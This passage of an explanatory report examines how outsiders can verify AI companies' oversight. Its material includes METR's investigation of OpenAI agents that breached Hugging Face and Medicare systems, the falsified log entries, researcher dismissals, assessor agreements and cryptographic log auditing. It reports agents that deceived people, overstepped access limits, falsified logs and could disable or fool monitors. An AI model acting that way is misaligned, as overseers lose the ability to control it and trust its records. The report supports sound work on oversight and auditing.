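- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes
- earlier incidents in training, and anything after 13 July.

METR also couldn't question the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had locked the model away. It had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and depended on the records the company supplied. To check whether the records were complete, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked in them for the action that had produced each message. They concluded that the agents in the records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Outside assessors could use the same method to check a coverage figure.

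The investigators couldn't read everything themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found no sign that it had lied but couldn't rule that out.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of its scope and terms. METR said that, apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also acknowledged that in some judgement calls it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, so the report's tone may be somewhat softened.

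METR's report is therefore strong evidence about what the agents did, but weak evidence about whether OpenAI's oversight works. METR wants investigations to go further. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR proposes that investigators establish which safeguards were active and whether the planned fixes address the causes. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

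Even this limited investigation gave readers a way to check OpenAI's account. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts to falsify records it observed had affected the logs its monitors see. METR found clear evidence of falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI had given it. The two may be describing different logs, but someone who had read only OpenAI's report would have had no reason to ask which logs it meant.

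### Medicare and Anthropic

OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI knew about this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after it happened. Depending on when in August it found out, OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days to report what it knew, compared with less than a day in the Hugging Face case. It may have needed some of that time to establish what had happened, but it also had much more to gain from waiting than it had there, because Hugging Face had already announced its breach and was looking for the culprit.

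Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported that these evaluations went back as far as April, so the public may have learned of some of the activity three months late. Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, and OpenAI's incident may have prompted Anthropic to look harder at its own records.

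### Why known incidents are a biased sample

The public can count only the incidents that someone has detected and disclosed. Suppose Company A has 10 incidents in a year, detects eight and discloses all eight. Company B has 40, detects eight and discloses four. The public would see half as many incidents at Company B as at Company A, even though Company B had four times as many.

Selection also distorts which kinds of incident the public hears about. Hugging Face could detect and announce an attack on its own systems, but when an agent sabotages research inside a company, there is no outside victim to report it. Suppose 20 of 100 incidents affect other organisations and 80 stay inside the company. If the public learns of 60% of the external incidents and 5% of the internal ones, it will hear about 12 external incidents and 4 internal ones. External incidents will then make up three-quarters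 of the known cases, but only a fifth of all cases.

Investigating one incident can uncover others. OpenAI disclosed the unauthorised activity of May only after the attack on Hugging Face, when it searched millions of past agent runs. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying the organisations they affected. An increase in disclosures during such a review doesn't show that agents are behaving worse.

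A company could estimate how many incidents it has missed by borrowing a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose monitors find 20 incidents, employees independently find 15, and 10 are on both lists. The estimated total is

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30.

The two lists contain 25 different incidents, so about five are missing from both. By this method, OpenAI's monitor missed nothing in the period before March, because it had flagged every interaction employees reported. But the method assumes the two lists are independent. Employees and monitors probably both catch the most obvious misbehaviour, which makes the estimate of missed incidents too low.

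### What employees can know

Employees can know which agents a coverage figure leaves out, which test results the company didn't publish and how managers responded to a warning. Much of this never appears in an incident report. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent to OpenAI on 29 October. Citing The New York Times, the members wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time.

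The employees' warning deserves considerable weight because it was specific, it came from people in a position to know, and OpenAI's technical report later confirmed that monitoring had concentrated on coding rather than research work such as evaluations. The reported answer from executives is harder to check, and the lawmakers' letter isn't a second source for it because it repeats the newspaper's account. The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI hadn't mentioned the warnings when it replied to an earlier letter in August.

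No employee sees everything, however. An engineer may know that a monitor is off in one test environment but not that another team is watching the same agents another way. Employees' testimony is most reliable about what they saw or did, and less reliable about the company's motives or about teams they never worked with.

Confidentiality makes testimony harder to assess, because an employee who can't show a document or name a system has to be vague about the details that would let others check the claim. Speaking out can also cost an employee money. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company. Someone who gives up money to speak freely is probably sincere, but may still be mistaken.

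### The October dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who worked on METR's investigation. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing Signal messages with him. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press.

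OpenAI says it dismissed the three for violating its policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It didn't give details because it generally keeps employment matters private, it said. A spokeswoman said the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

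All three say they never shared confidential information outside the company, but their accounts of the dismissals differ:

- Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him, without details or anything in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.
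- Balesni said that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared a safety proposal with Greenblatt, but says that he removed company secrets and had permission to discuss it.
- Wang said that OpenAI told her it was for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't the problem.

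The researchers have made detailed statements that OpenAI could contradict with documents, which is mild evidence that the researchers are sincere. But OpenAI may have evidence it can't properly publish, and both sides have reputations to protect. They may also disagree about what the rules allowed rather than what happened. Korbak regarded talking to METR as his job, and he wants companies to set clear rules for how staff can deal with auditors.

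The dispute is weak evidence about how well OpenAI's monitors work. Knowing whether the researchers broke a confidentiality rule, or whether OpenAI treated them unfairly, wouldn't settle whether they are right about the risks. Their claims about oversight therefore need separate evidence. For example, Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access. The long list of subjects outside METR's scope partly supports him, although METR described OpenAI's staff as forthcoming. thezvi reports that all three researchers have since criticised the terms OpenAI agreed with outside assessors in November.

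Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may make other employees' silence less reassuring. CNBC reports Balesni as saying that former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their phones. Suppose 10 employees know that a published metric is misleading, and each independently has a 10% chance of saying so publicly. The chance that all of them stay silent is

0.9^10 ≈ 35%.

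If fear reduces each person's chance of speaking to 2%, the chance that nobody speaks rises to 82%. A reader who started with even odds that the metric was misleading and then heard nothing should lower that probability to 26% in the first case but only to 45% in the second.

### How whistleblower channels work in practice

A whistleblower channel gives employees a way to report a danger or violation without going through their own manager. Most reports start inside the company, with a hotline, a compliance team or a board committee. Someone decides whether the report is serious, investigates it and, in a good system, tells the employee what happened. California's SB 53 requires large developers to accept anonymous reports from staff who work on serious risks. An employee who gets no adequate answer may go to a regulator, a lawmaker or a journalist, but usually has less control over what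 happens next.

Anonymity is difficult in a small team. If only four people know that a monitor missed a test, a report about it almost identifies its author. Investigators may also answer to the executives whose decision is in question. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI employees had no confidential way to give information to the investigators in the inquiry that preceded chief executive Sam Altman's return to the company's board in 2024.

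After their dismissal, the researchers sent their concerns to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promises on outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor models and explain how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it, and suggests that clear rules for staff would be a better test. The House Democrats asked for a similarly concrete promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information.

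Outsiders could judge a reporting channel better if companies published how many reports it received, how many led to an investigation and how long employees waited for an answer. These numbers would have the same weakness as incident counts. A channel might receive no reports because the company has no problems or because nobody dares to use it. To help distinguish the two, someone outside the company could run an anonymous survey on whether employees know about the channel and would trust it.

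## Outside assessors with confidential access

An employee who warns the public about weak oversight usually can't show the records the warning is based on. A company can let an outside assessor study those records and report the findings to the public, generally without publishing the records themselves. How much the public learns depends on what the company lets the assessor see, test and say.

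Suppose a developer claims that its monitor examines 99% of agent sessions. An assessor could check this in five steps:

1. The assessor and the company agree which agents and which months the claim covers.
2. The company hands over its monitoring logs and its computing records, which include sessions that left no log.
3. The assessor picks sessions at random from the computing records and looks for each one in the monitoring logs.
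4. The assessor writes a full report for the company, which marks what it wants to keep confidential.
5. The assessor publishes the conclusion, the method and a note of what is missing.

A sample of 300 sessions would contain about 3 unmonitored ones if the claim were true, and about 30 if coverage were only 90%. The public would have much better evidence than the company's word, without ever seeing a session.

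The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes confirmation, in which an assessor checks whether a developer did its own assessment properly, from robustness assessment, in which the assessor uses independent methods. A robustness assessment has a better chance of finding a problem that the developer never looked for.

### The terms that matter

An assessment's scope determines which problems the assessor can find. For example, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident could not show whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, because METR and OpenAI had agreed to exclude that question.

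The choice of tests also matters, because an assessor who can only rerun the company's tests will miss whatever those tests miss. In its guidance, OpenAI asks evaluators of safeguards to describe the configuration they tested, how they tried to defeat it and how much effort they allowed.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that assessors often have little time and limited access, and that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes one consequence. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the safeguards on GPT-5.5, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, could not verify the final configuration. The fix may have worked, but the institute's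 earlier tests were not evidence that it did.

Payment is the most obvious threat to assessors' independence. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, although its *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies have provided model access and tokens. Its *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI gives assessors funding or subsidised computing and says payment never depends on the result.

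An assessor that refuses fees still isn't fully independent, because it needs the AI company to keep giving it access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, says in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

Publication rights vary widely. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and METR (2026) stated at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. In a pilot at OpenAI that summer, METR and Redwood Research could not independently disclose redactions. The Straits Times reports that both researchers in the pilot had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building.

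An assessor's freedom to say what is missing from a report can matter more than the right to publish a little more evidence, because readers who don't know that the company removed a page will assume the report is complete.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is the broadest assessment of this kind. It covers February and March 2026 and examines whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

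According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how they used those models internally. METR also drew on what companies told it about their monitoring, their models' architecture and some incidents they had not made public. Anthropic also let a METR researcher work inside the company for three weeks to test its monitors.

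METR separately assessed what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful and whether the safeguards would stop them. To measure capability, it used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges. The agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategy and stealth. To judge whether they would attempt harm, METR relied mainly on real incidents, the incentives created by training and companies' own adversarial tests. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken an extreme step to gain long-term power.

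METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

METR found that companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. METR thought current models would find this very hard, because they have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks and a monitor can read it. To support this judgement, METR tested how well models performed without written reasoning, but it relied on the companies' word that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. If a company was wrong about this, its monitors could be reading a misleading account of what the model was doing.

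Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a digest of METR's posts about the project, explains that METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which unpublished evidence could be made public. METR's main conclusions are about the companies as a group, so they don't help a customer or regulator decide which of the four has the weakest monitoring. The companies may have been more willing to take part for that reason.

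METR warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months. A week after it published the report, OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission, and their unauthorised activity continued for weeks. This is consistent with METR's conclusion about hiding from an investigation, which applied only to a company that was already looking. But anyone who remembered only that reassuring conclusion would have been too confident by June. METR argues for repeating such company-wide assessments periodically instead of assessing one model at its release.

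### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's own risk reports, criticising the arguments the company makes in them. Reviewing a report takes less work than a new investigation, but Anthropic chooses the questions and most of the evidence.

For its first review, METR (2025) received three kinds of unpublished evidence: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In March 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear but said that more analysis would improve parts of it.

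METR's May 2026 review covered the risk of Anthropic's models automating AI research. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, explained the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise its report similarly. Readers can therefore see what METR thought before Anthropic responded.

The Anthropic argument that METR (2026) reviewed relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including a staff survey and internal tests of research ability. METR had seen some of this material through other work but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. METR's opinion is therefore useful evidence about the argument, but not about whether the secrecy was necessary.

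SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 report. Dividing the work by expertise makes sense because few organisations could judge both a monitor and a claim about pathogens, but it leaves no assessor responsible for noticing problems that fall between chapters.

### The September pledges and what Anthropic did next

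On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

Earlier in the negotiations, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two unnamed people cited in a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. Three days later, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed. Anthropic said the Reuters report didn't accurately describe all its discussions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it hadn't worked with before. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information,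 not approve whole reports.

The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having staff watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An assessor can also leak information by accident. METR (2026) says it carries out security tests and audits at least once a year, yet earlier in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys, which gave access to public models. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. The risk of leaks is a good reason to control devices and copies of documents, but not an assessor's conclusions.

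More than 200 researchers signed a public letter in which evaluators asked, at a minimum, for broad access, control of their findings and protection from retaliation. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff and be open about limits on access.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic staff may otherwise share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

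Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but may still publish without approval. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face.

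Excluding architecture could matter because METR's confidence in monitoring in the Frontier Risk Report depended partly on knowing that the models' architecture prevented them from reasoning at length without writing the reasoning down. If a future Claude model had a different design, METR would need to know at least that. A formal answer on that one point would be enough, and Anthropic could give it without revealing the rest of the design.

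Others doubt whether six people can do the job. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that the six will spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, and Krell replies that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. His objection is strongest for rare problems. Six people could easily check 300 random sessions to test a coverage figure, but if one session in 100,000 had a serious flaw, that sample would have a 0.3% chance of including a flawed session.

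### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table combines details from thezvi and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce is a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

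| Assessor | What it examines | Reported length | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | four months, with a team of six | agreed claims, models and periods; approved staff |
| METR | misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that tests and monitors may have missed | none reported | one training run in the first phase |
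| Transluce | the quality and coverage of alignment tests carried out after a model's main training | six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | models' internal activity during training, to help monitor and debug it | none reported | main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

METR will set its own priorities within the chosen run. OpenAI acknowledges that this project is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. OpenAI and METR have reached only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitors.

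These projects could produce some of the evidence that OpenAI's own publications lack. If METR finds misbehaviour in the training run that the monitors missed, readers will learn something about the monitors' recall. But none of the published scopes specifically includes recalculating OpenAI's coverage figures, and thezvi objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

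Goodfire's independence is the hardest to judge. thezvi thinks its work looks like a contractor's, but also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If so, Goodfire may be less eager to please OpenAI than its role suggests. Helping OpenAI fix its training is valuable whether or not it counts as independent assessment.

### What Apollo may publish

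Apollo will investigate four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developer.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

It will publish one report on training incentives and another on tests, internal deployment and detectability. Both will list the questions it could not assess.

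OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says that OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to hide data just because it could look bad.

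This rule would be hard to enforce by itself, because an embarrassing finding will often contain something confidential. If Apollo found that a monitor missed a certain kind of sabotage, OpenAI could cite security as a reason to remove the description. But Apollo has the right to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, so it could still write that the monitor had a serious weakness and that OpenAI removed the supporting evidence.

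Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI provides a company attestation, which is a formal statement that the information is true, or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two weeks in March. If OpenAI attests to this, Apollo can publish it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring logs and publish what it finds. Without access to the logs, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to make an attestation and how that limits its conclusions.

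This rule is reasonable because engineers can misremember or may know only part of the story, and an attestation makes the company responsible for the statement. But OpenAI has more reason to attest to welcome facts than to unwelcome ones, so the published facts may give too favourable a picture. Readers should pay attention to any refusal, particularly on a simple question the company could answer from its records.

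The choice of employees also matters. OpenAI authorises the staff Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Suppose 10 of 200 relevant employees know about the March gap, and OpenAI authorises 20 of the 200. If it chose them at random, there would be about a 66% chance that at least one knew. If managers chose people from another team, the chance could be zero, even if nobody meant to hide anything.

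### Whether this is employee-level access

OpenAI argues that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet and says it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, says the assessors get "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. They may ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and can seek formal statements about things they learn informally. OpenAI says its procedures balance access against security and confidentiality. That balance is a reasonable aim for a first attempt, given how valuable its unreleased models would be to a competitor.

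ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord. They may well, because the accord doesn't specify how outside reviews should work, but Altman's September promise set a higher standard.

Critics say OpenAI has not met it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the scopes are very narrow and only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees. None of the assessors has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. An ordinary employee can read messages between colleagues and talk to any of them, but an Apollo researcher who hears from an unapproved employee has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

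That last condition is the most worrying because it affects the employees with the most to fear. An employee who has seen a monitoring failure that managers would rather ignore can't raise it privately with Apollo. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in October call the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise, and the published terms support them on this point.

OpenAI may also have legal reasons for caution that it has not mentioned. ITPro reports that California sued the company around the same time, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". Lawyers defending such a case would worry about what an assessor might write down.

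Apollo therefore does not have employee-level access, and Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes considerably closer to it. But Apollo has better terms than the summer pilot at OpenAI did, since it can tell readers how redactions and refused attestations affect its conclusions.

### AI Assurance Levels

Two assessors can reach the same favourable conclusion after very different amounts of checking. In January 2026, researchers proposed AI Assurance Levels to show that difference. They defined frontier AI auditing as outsiders rigorously verifying developers' safety and security claims and evaluating their systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep, secure access to unpublished information.

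The scale runs from AAL-1, for time-limited audits of particular systems, to AAL-4, for continuous verification that can withstand deception. The level describes how much confidence an audit can provide, not how safe the company is. A company could do badly in an AAL-4 audit, and another could do well at AAL-1 because the auditor didn't have time to find its problems.

Transluce's six-week assessment would rank near the bottom of this scale. METR's work at Anthropic has features of a higher level because it covers the company's practices as well as its models. But METR still depends largely on information from Anthropic, so its work is far from AAL-4. An assessor that had to allow for deception would need evidence that the company could not easily fake. For example, the assessor could compare the company's monitoring logs with records from an outside cloud provider, or inspect a system without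 warning.

A developer that publishes an assessment could state the assessment's level in the same sentence as the conclusion. This would be more useful than calling the assessment "independent", a word that applies to a one-day document review as well as to a year of work inside the company. The level would be reliable only if someone other than the developer assigned it.

### How a financial audit differs

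The paper that introduced the scale found that even the best current AI assessments lack features that are standard in more established industries. Financial auditing is a useful comparison because auditors also examine confidential records and publish a short opinion.

Financial auditors take fees from the companies they check. But at a company listed in the United States, a committee of the board hires the auditor, so the managers don't choose who checks their figures. The partner in charge has to change after five years, and the law bars the firm from selling many other types of service to that client. AI developers generally choose their own assessors and can decline to invite them back. Even under the Illinois law, the developer will hire the auditor.

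Financial auditors also work to detailed standards, and in the United States a public board inspects their work. Under those standards, an auditor can't give an unqualified opinion if managers withhold evidence the auditor needs. An AI developer, however, can keep an assessor away from its most important systems and still advertise a favourable report on the rest. A similar rule for AI would prevent assessors from endorsing a company's oversight as a whole unless they had seen how the company monitors the agents with the most access.

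Another standard practice is to get evidence from outside the company, such as by asking a bank to confirm a balance. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after its auditor, EY, could not confirm €1.9 billion in supposed bank balances. EY had approved the company's accounts for years before that, so the value of an audit depends on the auditor's willingness to check.

This comparison works better for coverage and response times, which resemble sales or bank balances, than for recall against an agent trying to avoid the monitor, because no accounting rule shows how to verify such recall.

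American investors can sue an auditor that certified accounts in share offering documents if those accounts turn out to be materially false. The auditor then has to show that it investigated reasonably. Someone harmed by an AI system after relying on an assessor's report would have a much less certain case. Liability would give assessors a reason to be thorough, but a nonprofit might respond by publishing only vague conclusions or refusing the work. It might be better to hold assessors liable for knowingly or recklessly false statements, but not for honest mistakes, since the field has no agreed tests yet.

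## Technical proof without full disclosure

An outside assessor usually has to trust that the records a company hands over are genuine, and the public has to trust the assessor. Cryptography and secure hardware can replace some of this trust with calculations that others can check, while the records stay private. The basic methods are well established, but systems that apply them to AI are mostly research prototypes.

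### How a proof could work

Suppose a developer claims that its monitor examined all of the million sessions its agents ran in October. It could support this claim in four steps:

1. The developer makes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the logs without revealing them. It adds a secret random number to each session's log and runs the result through a hash function, a formula that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character would change the fingerprint. The developer then combines the fingerprints in pairs, again and again, until only one is left, and publishes that one.
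2. An assessor picks 300 sessions at random. For each one, the developer hands over the log and the 20 or so other fingerprints that connect it to the published one. If anyone has edited the log since the commitment, the fingerprints won't match.
3. For each of the 300 sessions, the developer provides a hardware attestation, which is a signed message from a secure processor showing which program it ran. The assessor checks that the program was the stated monitor and that it read this particular log.
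4. If the developer doesn't want to show even 300 logs, it can provide a zero-knowledge proof that the monitor's calculation gave the stated result. The assessor can check the proof without seeing the log or the monitor.

The structure in the first step is called a Merkle tree. *Right to History* (2026) notes that Certificate Transparency, a public record that helps protect billions of website certificates, already uses it. The proofs are small. In earlier research the paper cites, a log of 80 million events needed 3 kilobytes of proof.

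If 1% of the committed entries were never monitored, the chance that 300 random draws miss every one of them is

0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%.

About one company in 20 with a gap of this size would therefore pass. The total number of sessions hardly matters, but finding smaller gaps takes many more draws. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that 3,200 draws would have a 96% chance of revealing false reporting if it affected 0.1% of records.

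The developer must publish its fingerprint before it learns which sessions the assessor will pick. Otherwise it would need honest records for only those 300. Some systems calculate the sample from the published fingerprint. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) explains how a dishonest developer could exploit this. It could make a trivial change to its records, look at the resulting sample, and repeat until the sample missed everything it wanted to hide. In the paper's test with GPT-2, a small older model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. At that speed, a developer with a 5% chance of passing on each attempt would need about 20 attempts on average, or a quarter of a second.

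To prevent this, *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) derives the sample from a public random number that appears only after the logging deadline. Anyone can then recalculate which records the auditors should have checked. The company must also commit to only one version of its logs, because if it could register many, it could later keep whichever one produced the most favourable sample.

### What the hardware and the mathematics establish

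A secure processor runs a program in an isolated area that the machine's owner cannot alter, and takes a fingerprint of the program as it loads. It can then sign a message containing the fingerprints of the program, its input and its output, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for. This method can also keep a log private, because the processor can run a monitor on the whole log and release only the monitor's verdict.

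The assessor still has to trust the manufacturer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence is only as strong as the secure processor's design and depends on an up-to-date list of approved programs. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics rather than on trust in the manufacturer, but producing one takes far more computing than running the monitor.

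Neither method necessarily shows when the monitor ran. A developer could leave its monitor off throughout October, run it on the stored logs in December, and still prove that it had examined every session. To show that monitoring happened in time to be useful, the developer would have to publish fingerprints of the monitor's results while the monitor was running, perhaps every hour.

### Activity missing from the log

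A commitment shows that nobody has changed the logs since the developer published the fingerprint, but not that the logs include every session. If 100,000 sessions left no log, all 300 draws would come from the other sessions and could look perfect.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that better signatures cannot show that a log is complete. If two companies have identical logs, but one also had an unlogged session that broke its rules, any check that uses only the logs must give the same result for both. It therefore can't confirm that either company followed its rules. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into records kept by an agent's own software. Linking the entries with hashes exposed none of them, while a separate log kept outside that software exposed them all. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes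 a tamper-evident log for agents, lists completeness as an "explicit non-goal".

The assessor therefore needs a second record that the agent and its developer don't control. The most general one is an account of computing use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre registers what its chips did, a verifier checks the register, and the operator shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that secure hardware could issue a receipt for each piece of work, and the operator could add up the receipts to show what its chips had not done.

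This works better for training than for agents. Suppose a developer's 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the developer can account for 99% of those hours. The other 72,000 chip-hours would be far too few to train a frontier model. But if the average agent session used half a chip-hour, they would be enough for 144,000 unlogged sessions. Scher and Thiergart also consider it difficult to monitor all use of a trained model, because the verifier has to know about every copy. They suggest keeping the model's weights in a data centre and monitoring that data centre closely.

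Network records could provide more detail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes devices that log random samples of the data entering and leaving AI chips. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway that would take a fingerprint of all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. But an agent that sabotaged a training run inside the data centre might never send anything through the gateway, so this record would miss some of the most serious misbehaviour. Both proposals are mainly meant for checking international agreements, rather than a company's monitoring.

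A simpler option is to make agents' actions pass through a system they can't control. In Zhao's invented example, an agent's signed log lists three emails and the company's mail gateway lists four. The mismatch reveals a problem, though it doesn't prove that the agent sent the fourth email, since a person could have used the same account. If the company runs the gateway, the second record protects it from a dishonest agent, but protecting the public from a dishonest company would require someone else, such as an outside cloud provider, to keep the record.

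### What researchers have demonstrated

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran three standard AI tests inside secure processors on Amazon's cloud. Their protocol keeps the auditor's test questions and the developer's model private, while the processor signs a message linking the model, the tests and the score. They used a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model. It processed fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs AI models. Most of the extra cost came from using ordinary processors instead of GPUs. They think a production version using GPUs that support secure computing might cost only about five times as much as normal use.

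*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) presents AFTUNE, an auditing system for customers who pay a cloud company to train or run a model they can't inspect. The company commits to its intermediate results as it works. The customer later picks random blocks of the calculation, and a secure processor repeats only those, so the whole model doesn't have to be put inside the processor.

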